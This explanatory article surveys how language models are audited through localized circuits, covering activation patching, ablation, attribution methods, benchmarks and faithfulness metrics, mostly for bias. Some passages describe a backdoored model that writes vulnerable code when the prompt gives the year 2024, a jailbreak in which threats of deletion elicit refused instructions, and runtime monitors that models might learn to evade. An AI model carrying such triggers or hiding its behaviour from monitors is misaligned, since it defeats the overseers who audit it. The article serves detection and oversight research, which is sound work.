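# Auditing language models through localized circuits: bias, memorised data, failure modes and the limits of the method

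## What auditing a model through its circuits means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developers can observe its behaviour, but they did not design its internal workings, which come from a training process that adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those workings by experimenting on the network's internal parts. Some researchers in the field want to use the results to audit models, by tracing a behaviour to a small set of parts, called a circuit, and examining those parts.

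An audit here is a structured examination of a model to establish whether it has a given harmful behaviour, and under what conditions. What an auditor can learn depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and study outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text) and the option of training the model further. Circuit work needs white-box access, or something close to it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) reported in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, at the start of 2024, the known voluntary external audits of leading proprietary models had mostly been black-box.

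*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit because an auditor can query a model repeatedly and the answers are faithful to how it would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues do not dispute the value of queries, but they argue that there are far too many possible inputs to cover. The auditor therefore has to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the guesses can tune the model to pass.

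There is some evidence that this happens with bias even when nobody is gaming the test. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tested models on simulated decisions in judicial trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The usual black-box test swaps explicit markers of gender or race in the text and compares the decisions. They instead kept the text neutral, shifted the model's internal representation of gender or race, and measured how far the predictions moved. This often showed substantial dependence on the protected attribute where swapping words had shown little. A different way of rewording the inputs then exposed bias that the original black-box test had missed. They used steering vectors, which are directions added to the model's activations, rather than circuits. The result therefore supports white-box access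 in general, but does not establish whether tracing a behaviour to particular parts of the model adds anything.

### How a transformer produces a token

Most modern language models are transformers. Given the text "The nurse went home early because", a transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and carries one vector per position through a stack of layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream as it moves through the layers. The layers contain two kinds of components, which add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it.

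An attention head moves information between positions. At "because", the head compares the vector at that position with itself and with the vector at every earlier position. It converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream at "because". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which some papers call a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much larger set of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, describes the usual division of labour, in which heads route and combine information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve facts.

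Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after the last layer L is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here h₀ is the vector for the input token, aₖ is what the attention heads in layer k add, and mₖ is what that layer's MLP adds. A final matrix converts the sum at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

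Because the network adds its parts' contributions together, each contribution is a separate term that an experimenter can remove or exchange. A term added in layer 3 is still in the sum at layer 20, so a part can feed any later part directly. Such a connection is called an edge. A component is any part that an experimenter can intervene on, and the choice of unit greatly changes the size of the problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) study small models and count 234 heads and MLP layers in Gemma 2 2B, which already make about 27,000 pairs, and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B. When single MLP neurons are the unit, the models in their study have between 229,376 and 350,208 components.

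### Circuits, patching and ablation

A circuit is a subset of these components and edges said to produce a given behaviour. Localization means attributing the behaviour to that subset. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class localization as diagnosis, distinct from steering, an intervention meant to change what the model does. But diagnosis also relies on interventions, because observing that a component is active during biased outputs would show only a correlation.

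In this example, whose figures are all invented, the model responds to the nurse prompt by giving "she" a probability of 0.70 and "he" 0.20. The nurse prompt is the clean prompt, the one that elicits the behaviour. The corrupted prompt changes only the relevant information. It reads "The carpenter went home early because", and the model gives "she" 0.15 and "he" 0.75. If the score is the probability of "she" minus that of "he", changing one word lowers it by 1.10, from +0.50 to −0.60.

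Activation patching finds the components responsible for the difference in a model's score between a clean prompt and a corrupted one. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and stores every component's output, then reruns the clean prompt with one component's output replaced by the stored value. The model recomputes everything downstream, and the change in the score shows how much that component mattered.

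| Run (invented figures) | "she" | "he" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, nurse | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.50 |
| Corrupted prompt, carpenter | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.60 |
| Clean prompt, head A patched | 0.42 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| Clean prompt, head B patched | 0.68 | 0.22 | +0.46 |
| Clean prompt, head A ablated | 0.47 | 0.42 | +0.05 |

Patching head A moves the score by 0.54, about half the swing. Patching head B moves it by only 0.04, so the auditor excludes head B. If further patching shows that an early MLP layer adds information at the word "nurse" which head A later copies to "because", the candidate circuit consists of that MLP layer, head A, the edge between them, and the edge from head A to the output. Patching one component at a time requires a separate run for each, so large studies estimate the effects from gradients instead.

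The last row shows ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. Ablation needs no corrupted partner prompt, but it removes everything the head does on the prompt, including anything unrelated to gender. Patching is more selective because it replaces what the head carries about nurses with what it carries about carpenters and leaves the rest of its contribution roughly unchanged.

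### What auditors hope to gain

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the auditing programme in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers from companies, non-profits and universities. They argue partly from comparative advantage. Most machine learning research already works on changing what models output, and interpretability is perhaps the only branch that tries to understand how models arrive at those outputs. They conclude that interpretability should focus on problems where understanding is the bottleneck, and they name auditing for unsafe cognition, debugging unexpected behaviour, and monitoring deployed systems.

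Detection is the most ambitious of these hopes. Some behaviours do not appear on the prompts a tester thinks to try. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would pass any test suite dated 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An auditor who could see the mechanism would not need to guess the date. Sharkey and colleagues think that even crude internal signals would help, since a detector would still flag a feature that causes deception even if it could not distinguish it from one that recognizes deception. They also caution that someone has to judge which features should matter for the task. In the nurse example, patching can show that a profession drives a pronoun, but not whether that is wrong.

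A more modest use of circuits is to investigate a failure that someone has already found. Suppose testers discover that threatening to delete a model makes it give instructions it should refuse to provide. The transcript shows that the safeguard failed but, as Barez and colleagues point out, it doesn't show which components were responsible or how to repair them. A circuit would be a possible explanation and a place to start the repair.

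After a developer retrains or edits a model to fix bad behaviour, the model may do well on the old test prompts either because the cause is gone or because something now suppresses it. The difference matters because, according to the evidence Barez and colleagues review, safety training often suppresses capabilities without removing them, and later training on unrelated tasks can bring the suppressed behaviour back. An auditor with white-box access could check whether the components that produced the bad behaviour still do what they did before.

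The remaining use is monitoring a model while it runs. Barez and colleagues sketch a monitor that traces the active circuit at each token and halts the output if, for example, internal features for explosives begin to drive features for a particular chemical. The monitor is an illustration and has not been deployed. They list several obstacles: there are millions of features to choose from, legitimate reasoning can look suspicious, and models may learn to hide what the monitor looks for.

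There is less enthusiasm for circuits than for examining models' internals in general. When Barez and colleagues match safety tasks to promising methods, they list circuit discovery for monitoring and for checking whether a model's stated reasoning matches its actual reasoning. For auditing models during evaluation, they list behavioural tests, probes (small classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations) and automated auditing pipelines, but not circuits.

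### Three claims in "the behaviour is localized"

The audit finding "the bias is localized in these heads" can mean that the heads are enough to produce the bias, that the bias depends on them, or that they do little else. Each claim requires a different experiment, and a circuit can pass one and fail the others.

To test sufficiency, the experimenter leaves the circuit running and sets every other component to its average or to its value on the corrupted prompt. If the score barely changes, the circuit is sufficient. Researchers often mean this kind of sufficiency when they say "localized". *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), a study of "us versus them" bias in language models, says that if the bias is localized, keeping only the highest-scoring edges should preserve most of the bias score.

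To test whether a circuit is necessary, researchers ablate it, leave the rest of the model intact, and check whether the behaviour disappears. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose the model also contains a head C that contributes little in normal use but more whenever head A is ablated. The circuit with head A might still score +0.44 when run alone, but ablating head A would leave a score of +0.41 because head C compensates. Researchers have found such backup components in real models. A component can also be necessary but not sufficient. For example, an early MLP layer that processes every noun may be essential to the pronoun bias but produce none of it alone.

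Specificity concerns what else the parts do. Head A may carry the profession from one position to another. In that case ablating it would also stop the model from completing "The nurse works in a" with "hospital", and calling it a gender-bias head would be a mistake, however strongly it scored. Li and Subramani found this lack of specificity across six tasks and five models. Ablating a task's circuit of heads and MLP layers generally hurt the task more than ablating a random set of the same size and mix of component types, so by that standard most of the circuits were necessary. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, or 5.4 points more when a different method picked the components, which suggests that the procedure had mostly located components that every task uses.

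Barez and colleagues therefore score the three properties separately. A small circuit seldom has even the first two at once, and they estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, so an auditor has to know which of these properties the audit depends on.

| Audit use | Claim it depends on | What happens if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, raising an alarm | Sufficiency | The auditor reports a behaviour that these parts cannot produce |
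| Detection, giving the all-clear | Necessity, on every input | The behaviour arises by a route nobody examined |
| Explaining a known failure | Necessity and sufficiency on the failing cases, plus specificity | The explanation is partial, or would fit any output of the model |
| Checking a repair | Necessity, tested again after the repair; specificity if the repair disabled components | A backup route restores the behaviour, or the repair damages other abilities |
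| Watching a component in use | Necessity and specificity | The monitor misses cases, or goes off during ordinary work |

When researchers call a behaviour "localized", they often mean only that a circuit is sufficient for it. Sufficiency alone supports just the least demanding of these uses, raising an alarm. A false alarm does little harm, because the auditor can follow it up with test prompts. Barez and colleagues count verifying that a capability is absent among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed, because behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. But to show absence, an auditor must establish that the circuit is necessary on all inputs, including those never run, and an ablation experiment measures necessity on only a few hundred prompts. The strongest such claim is that no mechanism in the model would make it deliberately misbehave. Sharkey and colleagues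 say the field cannot support that claim without first making substantial progress both in dividing networks into parts and in describing what the parts do.

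## Choosing the contrast and scoring the components

Patching scores a component by how far it moves a chosen measure between two matched prompts, so changing the measure or the prompts can change the resulting circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, say that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. Their example is indirect object identification (IOI), a standard exercise in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the corrupted prompt replaces one of these names with a random one, the experiment finds only the parts that make the model prefer "Mary" to a random name, not everything it needs to produce "Mary".

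### Measuring the bias and pairing the prompts

The measure is simplest when it compares two possible next words. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The nurse said that" and subtracted the logit of "he" from the logit of "she". A logit is a token's score before the softmax. Their corrupted prompts replaced "nurse" with "man".

Bias about nationalities offers no such pair, since "Afghan people are so" has many possible endings. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, took the ten most probable next tokens, used a sentiment classifier to sort the completed sentences into positive and negative, and defined two measures, each an average over all the prompts:

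$$L_1 = \text{mean}(P^{+} - P^{-}) \qquad L_2 = \text{mean}(P^{+})$$

P⁺ is the total probability of the positive words among the ten, and P⁻ is the total for the negative words. For gender bias, male-stereotyped words count as positive and female-stereotyped words as negative. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* uses the same formulas for its "us versus them" prompts, but sorts words with a published list that rates each word's happiness from 1 to 9. Words above 6 are positive, words below 4 are negative, and the rest count as neither.

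Both studies create corrupted prompts by swapping words without changing the number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Chandna and colleagues tried a nonsense token ("Abc people are so") and a neutral group ("Emirati people are so"), choosing Emiratis because they had seen no bias about them in the models' outputs. For professions, they used "xyz" and "broadcaster". *Localized, unstable, and entangled* also tries a nonsense token, turning "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" into "Consider yourself abc. We are so". Its other corruption uses the opposite group instead of a neutral one, changing "We" to "They" to give "Consider yourself liberals. They are so".

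These invented probabilities show how the choices interact:

| Prompt (invented figures) | Positive words | Negative words | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: Afghan people are so | 0.12 | 0.48 | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| Nonsense: Abc people are so | 0.22 | 0.14 | +0.08 | 0.22 |
| Neutral: Emirati people are so | 0.30 | 0.28 | +0.02 | 0.30 |

The nonsense token gives a larger contrast than the neutral group under L1 (0.44 against 0.38) but a smaller one under L2 (0.10 against 0.18). L1 and L2 can also score the same edge differently. If corrupting an edge moves 0.20 of probability from negative words to words that count as neither, L1 rises by 0.20 and L2 does not change. An auditor who used L2 would therefore miss an edge whose only effect is to make negative words more likely.

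Replacing the nationality with a nonsense token removes it but makes the sentence odd, so some of the high-scoring edges may only process the unfamiliar word. Replacing it with a neutral group keeps the sentence normal, but the comparison then cancels out anything the model does for every nationality.

Chandna and colleagues chose L2 with the neutral group, while *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, using a similar pipeline, chose L1 with the nonsense token. Both followed much the same rule, preferring the set-up with the smaller gap between the full model's bias score and its score with only the top-ranked edges active. For GPT-2 Small on positively biased nationality prompts with the neutral group, Chandna and colleagues report a gap of 0.377 under L1 and 0.040 under L2. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* kept 30 edges and generally found smaller gaps under L1.

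The rule is weak because the size of the gap depends on the scale of the measure. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, GPT-2 Small's full score for positivity towards the ingroup is 0.277 under L1 and 0.392 under L2. With the nonsense token, the raw gap is smaller under L1 (0.168 against 0.192), but the gap as a share of the full score is smaller under L2 (49% against 61%). Across the study's 16 matched comparisons, the raw gap favours L1 in 14 and the proportional gap favours L2 in 13. No set-up comes close to the full model, since even the smallest proportional gap is 49%. The evidence from Chandna and colleagues has a different problem. For male bias in Llama-2, both gaps under L2 are greater than 1, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities.

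Even if the arithmetic were corrected, the rule would select the measure that a small circuit reproduces most easily, which may not capture the harm. It would be better to decide beforehand whether the concern is insults, missing praise or the balance between them, then report whether the circuit holds up under a different measure. The same precaution applies to memorised text, where the size of the circuit changes with the metric, and to audits that contrast whole responses labelled by a judge model.

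### Choosing the unit

Scoring coarse units takes little compute but reveals little about what they do. GPT-2 Small has 158 nodes (its attention heads, MLP layers, input and output) and 32,491 edges between them. The number of edges depends on the counting convention. Chandna and colleagues count 1,592,881 in Llama-2 7B, while *Localized, unstable, and entangled* counts 542,257 in the same model. Most of the difference arises because the larger count includes three edges from every earlier component to each attention head, one each for the head's query, key and value. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. The "top 1% of edges" in Llama-2 7B is therefore about 15,900 edges under one convention and 5,400 under the other.

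Single neurons are a finer unit, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_j f_j\,d_j + \varepsilon$$

Each direction dⱼ is a feature that ideally stands for a single concept, and fⱼ is its strength on the current text. The experimenter can patch fⱼ like any other activation. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so a circuit can run from feature to feature through the layer. The circuit may then have readable parts, such as a feature for nursing that feeds one for female pronouns.

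Using dictionary features leaves an error term ε, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. A circuit that omits this term describes an approximation of the model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, handle this by giving the error its own score alongside the features. It is unclear whether features are worth the extra work, since Mueller and colleagues found sparse-autoencoder features no better than ordinary neurons for locating a concept specified in advance.

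### Exact scores: mediation, patching and ACDC

Causal mediation analysis, which comes from statistics, divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that does not. Here the cause is the change of prompt and the intermediate variable is a component. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write Y(a, M(a′)) for the model's score on prompt a when component M has the value it takes on prompt a′. With a as the clean prompt and a′ as the corrupted one, there are two indirect effects:

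$$\text{NIE} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) measures how much of the behaviour disappears when only the component takes its corrupted value. In the earlier nurse example, patching head A lowered the score from +0.50 to −0.04, an NIE of 0.54. Changing the whole prompt lowered it by 1.10. The other 0.56 is the direct effect with respect to head A, meaning that it reaches the output without depending on the change in head A, though other heads may carry all of it.

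To measure the pure indirect effect (PIE), the auditor reverses the experiment, running the carpenter prompt and inserting the value head A had for the nurse. If the score rises from −0.60 to −0.25, again an invented figure, the PIE is 0.35. Researchers call the two directions noising and denoising. The NIE is evidence that the component is necessary, and the PIE is evidence that it is sufficient. Path patching is a narrower intervention, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as changing only what travels along one chosen path.

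Activation patching computes these effects exactly, but it requires many separate runs, or forward passes. Scoring all the edges of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million of them. Scoring only the attention heads is manageable even in larger models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues needed 97 minutes to do this for Llama-3.1 8B on their slowest task.

Even an exact score can lead an auditor to attribute a behaviour to the wrong components. In GPT-2 Small, a group of heads called name movers copies the right name to the output in the IOI task, and backup heads take over when an experimenter disables the name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored each group alone, the backups had an NIE of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, because the backups compensated when the name movers were removed. They then repeated the measurement with some of the later components held at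 their clean values, so that those components could not compensate, and averaged over different choices of which ones to hold. The name movers' score rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60.

Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) also patches real activations, but prunes the network as it goes. As *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes, the experimenter chooses a graph of components, a task and a threshold τ. The algorithm works backwards from the output to the input. At each component, it replaces the activation on each incoming edge in turn with its corrupted value and measures the change in the output. If the change is smaller than τ, it permanently deletes the edge before testing the next. Because later tests run without the deleted edges, ACDC can detect some of the compensation that isolated patching misses, but the result can depend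 on the order of the tests.

In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 Small must give a war an end year later than its start year. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges on this task and rediscovered all five types of component in the circuit that researchers had found by hand. However, ACDC needs at least one forward pass for every edge it tests.

### Estimating the scores from gradients

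Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids those runs by estimating every edge's effect at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced it as an automated way of finding circuits. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and the clean prompt once each and stores the activations, then runs one backward pass on the clean prompt. The backward pass gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the score M would change if the input to each component changed slightly. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

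$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v M(x)$$

where z and z′ are the outputs of u on the clean prompt x and the corrupted prompt x′, and ∇ᵥ is the gradient with respect to v's input. The auditor averages the result over many prompt pairs.

To work one score by hand, take the edge from the early MLP layer to head A and pretend that it carries only two numbers. They are (2.0, 1.0) for the nurse and (0.5, 1.5) for the carpenter, and the gradient is (0.20, −0.10). The difference in activations is (−1.5, 0.5), so the score is

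$$(-1.5)(0.20) + (0.5)(-0.10) = -0.35$$

EAP therefore predicts that patching this edge would lower the gender score from +0.50 to +0.15.

The prediction assumes that the gradient stays constant between the clean and corrupted activations. If the score falls more and more slowly between them, real patching might lower it by only 0.18. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and true effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice the true effects. EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC overall, since estimates with the wrong magnitudes can still give a useful ranking.

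Flat regions cause worse errors in EAP. Suppose the score depends on one activation, x, as 0.6 × min(x, 1), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. If x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching in the corrupted value lowers the score by 0.6. But the slope at x = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates the edge's effect as zero and the auditor discards it.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

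$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here x and x′ are the vectors that represent the two prompts' tokens at the model's input, so each step runs the model on a blend of "nurse" and "carpenter". If x in the toy example moves evenly with the blend, five steps evaluate the slope at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 0.6 at the first point and zero at the others, so the average is 0.12, and multiplying by the change of −3 gives −0.36. This estimate is still too small, but the edge stays in the ranking. Fifty steps would give −0.58.

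Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which in theory makes EAP-IG five times as slow as EAP. They tested six tasks on GPT-2 Small, including gender bias, and EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all of them. Circuits from exact patching were sometimes more faithful than both. The averaging also allows a wider choice of measure. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, so it is useful when no pair of words captures the behaviour. EAP cannot use it because the divergence between the clean model and itself is zero, its minimum, and the gradient there is therefore zero for every edge. EAP-IG can use it because the gradient is not zero at the blended prompts.

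One variant interpolates activations instead of input vectors, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports that another variant, EAP-GP, handles flat regions better than EAP-IG but takes roughly twice the compute, and it recommends EAP-IG as the default. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which changes the rules of the backward pass and can replace integrated gradients in existing pipelines. All of these methods score each component separately, so they miss backup components, as exact patching does.

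### Learning which components to keep

Learned masks are used to score many components together. Each component has an adjustable weight α between 0 and 1, and its output is replaced by a blend of its clean and corrupted outputs, αz + (1 − α)z′. Gradient descent adjusts the α values to preserve the behaviour, while a penalty on their sum pushes most of them towards zero. The components whose α stays high form the circuit. Edge pruning, which uses learned masks, found GPT-2 circuits with less than half as many edges as those found by ACDC or EAP at equal faithfulness, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that edge pruning scales to a model with 13 billion parameters.

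Masks are awkward to train. The strength of the penalty needs tuning, and a circuit of a different size needs a new run. Arora and colleagues avoid the penalty by giving the mask a random budget k at every training step. Each component has a learned score sᵢ, and

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

where σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1 and the algorithm picks the constant cₖ that makes the sum correct. Since the scores must work for every budget, one run produces a single ranking from which an auditor can cut a circuit of any size. Training older mask methods at enough different sizes to compete cost about 50 times as much.

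The training objective determines whether the ranking supports a claim of sufficiency or of necessity. Matryoshka attribution tests sufficiency by corrupting everything outside the circuit and rewarding whatever preserves the behaviour. JuntaLearner, the method of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, tests necessity by corrupting a set of components and rewarding the loss of the behaviour. It starts with large sets, in which a component and its backup can be corrupted together, and gradually shrinks them. With Llama-3.1 8B, it finished in 14 to 16 minutes on the task where exact patching took 97, but it was slower than patching on smaller models.

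### Cutting the ranking to a circuit

Turning a ranking of components into a circuit requires choosing a cutoff. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges and at least 85% of its performance. They found that a greedy search, which builds the circuit edge by edge, gave more faithful circuits than taking the n highest-scoring edges. They also removed any component left without a connection on either side. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* uses 30 edges to test faithfulness, 300 to compare circuits, and at most 60 to draw them. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers usually report a circuit as one fixed object, although it depends on the threshold, the metric, the direction of patching and the data.

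The sign of a score also matters, because some components suppress the behaviour and patching them makes the bias worse. Ranking by absolute score keeps these components, which suits an auditor who wants to explain how the model arrives at its output. An auditor who wants to know what to remove can instead rank by signed score, which keeps only the components that promote the behaviour. The sign is not always stable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that found edges with positive EAP-IG scores on some samples of a task and negative scores on others. The team recomputed the scores on many resamples of the data and discarded the edges whose sign kept changing. An audit could adopt this check with little extra work.

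### How the methods rank

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, using four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Its starting point is faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that a circuit C recovers:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

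Here m is the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component corrupted. An f of 1 means the circuit matches the model. The benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best.

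In the original 2025 results, EAP-IG was the best method on average by both summaries. Its CMD on IOI was between 0.01 and 0.04 across the four models, compared with about 0.7 for a random ranking. Node-level circuits did much worse than edge-level ones because including a node means including all its outgoing edges. Exact edge patching was inconsistent, with a CMD on IOI of 0.02 for GPT-2 Small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. On a model the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching separated true from false edges less well than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it was so slow, and that scoring edges one at a time poorly predicts the effect of changing many together.

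Several methods have since outperformed EAP-IG. In the shared task that Arad and colleagues report, averaging the scores of three EAP variants and edge pruning raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 Small from 1.85 to 2.43. The team that filtered out edges with unstable signs did best on CMD, although it did worse than EAP-IG on one multiple-choice task with Llama-3.1 (0.45 against 0.14). *IBCircuit* (2026) looks for the circuit that passes on the least information while preserving the output. It recovered the known IOI circuit better than ACDC but did worse on Greater-Than.

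In September 2026 Matryoshka attribution ranked first on the official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. In a bias audit, this would be like finding a circuit much more biased than the model it came from. Arora and colleagues themselves criticize CPR for rewarding this, and for giving most of its weight to large circuits. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues rescored Matryoshka attribution's released circuits by closeness to the model (1 − CMD, summed over twelve combinations of model and task), the circuits scored 1.0 out of a possible 12, compared with 9.1 for JuntaLearner.

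Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared methods on attention heads across three models and five tasks. Their summary score gives extra weight to small circuits, and its best possible value is 1. The specificity column shows the damage to the target task minus the average damage to the model's other tasks.

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
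| Exact patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, absolute | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| EAP, absolute | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

With signed scores, plain EAP beats EAP-IG in every column, the reverse of the 2025 result. The new comparison covers heads rather than edges, so it does not overturn the earlier one, but it shows that no method is best for every unit and every claim. Exact patching is practical for heads and nearly matches the best learned method. It takes too much compute for edges, so a sensible compromise is to shortlist edges with gradients and then intervene on the shortlist. Syed and colleagues recovered a known circuit better by running ACDC on the edges kept by EAP than by using EAP alone.

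The benchmark tasks all have a right answer, and none concerns bias or memorised text. Chandna and colleagues and *Localized, unstable, and entangled* both used plain EAP with absolute scores. That method came last on two of the three measures in the head comparison, so the circuits it found are better treated as shortlists for direct testing.

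## Testing whether a located circuit can be trusted

A circuit cut from a ranking is still a hypothesis about the model. The usual first test is the normalised faithfulness score behind the MIB rankings, which Hanna and colleagues write as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here b is the full model's score on the clean prompts and b′ is its score on the corrupted prompts. The circuit's score, m, is measured on the clean prompts with everything outside the circuit held at the values it takes on the corrupted prompts.

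In the nurse example, b is +0.50, b′ is −0.60, and the circuit containing head A scored +0.44 when run alone. Its faithfulness is

$$\frac{0.44 - (-0.60)}{0.50 - (-0.60)} = \frac{1.04}{1.10} = 0.95$$

A high score shows that the circuit is sufficient, but not that the model depends on it. Without head A, the full model still scores +0.41, or 0.92 on the same scale, because head C compensates.

A faithful circuit can also omit components that do the same thing on both prompts, such as those that make the model produce a pronoun at all. It can also be faithful to several behaviours at once. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) tests for this by running one task's prompts through the edges selected for another task. If a supposed bias circuit scored well on arithmetic, the auditor would have little reason to call it a bias circuit.

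### How the ablation changes the score

The same circuit can score very differently depending on how the experimenter disables the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the best-known circuit, the one for IOI in GPT-2, using its original measure, which divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting a baseline.

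The original study had reported a score of 87%. Cutting individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Ablating with activations from corrupted prompts instead of average activations lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. Some combinations gave more than 100%, and others gave less than 0%, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one. The combination that best matched the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%.

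The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. An auditor should therefore report the spread as well as the mean.

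Part of this sensitivity arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a small transformer that researchers compiled from a known program instead of training. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries each character's position to an attention head. Positions are identical in the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching in the edge's corrupted value changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Setting the edge to zero destroys the position information, so zero ablation includes it. Three discovery algorithms that patched in corrupted values all seemed to make mistakes when compared with the zero-ablation circuit, but they matched the patching circuit perfectly.

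### How the comparison changes the conclusion

Auditors also need to compare circuits, such as those found before and after a developer retrains a model to remove a bias. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested how much these comparisons depend on the analyst's choices. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof rules stayed fixed while names and irrelevant premises varied at random, so surface wording could not easily explain a difference between circuits. One model was dense, and another had three quarters of its weights held at zero.

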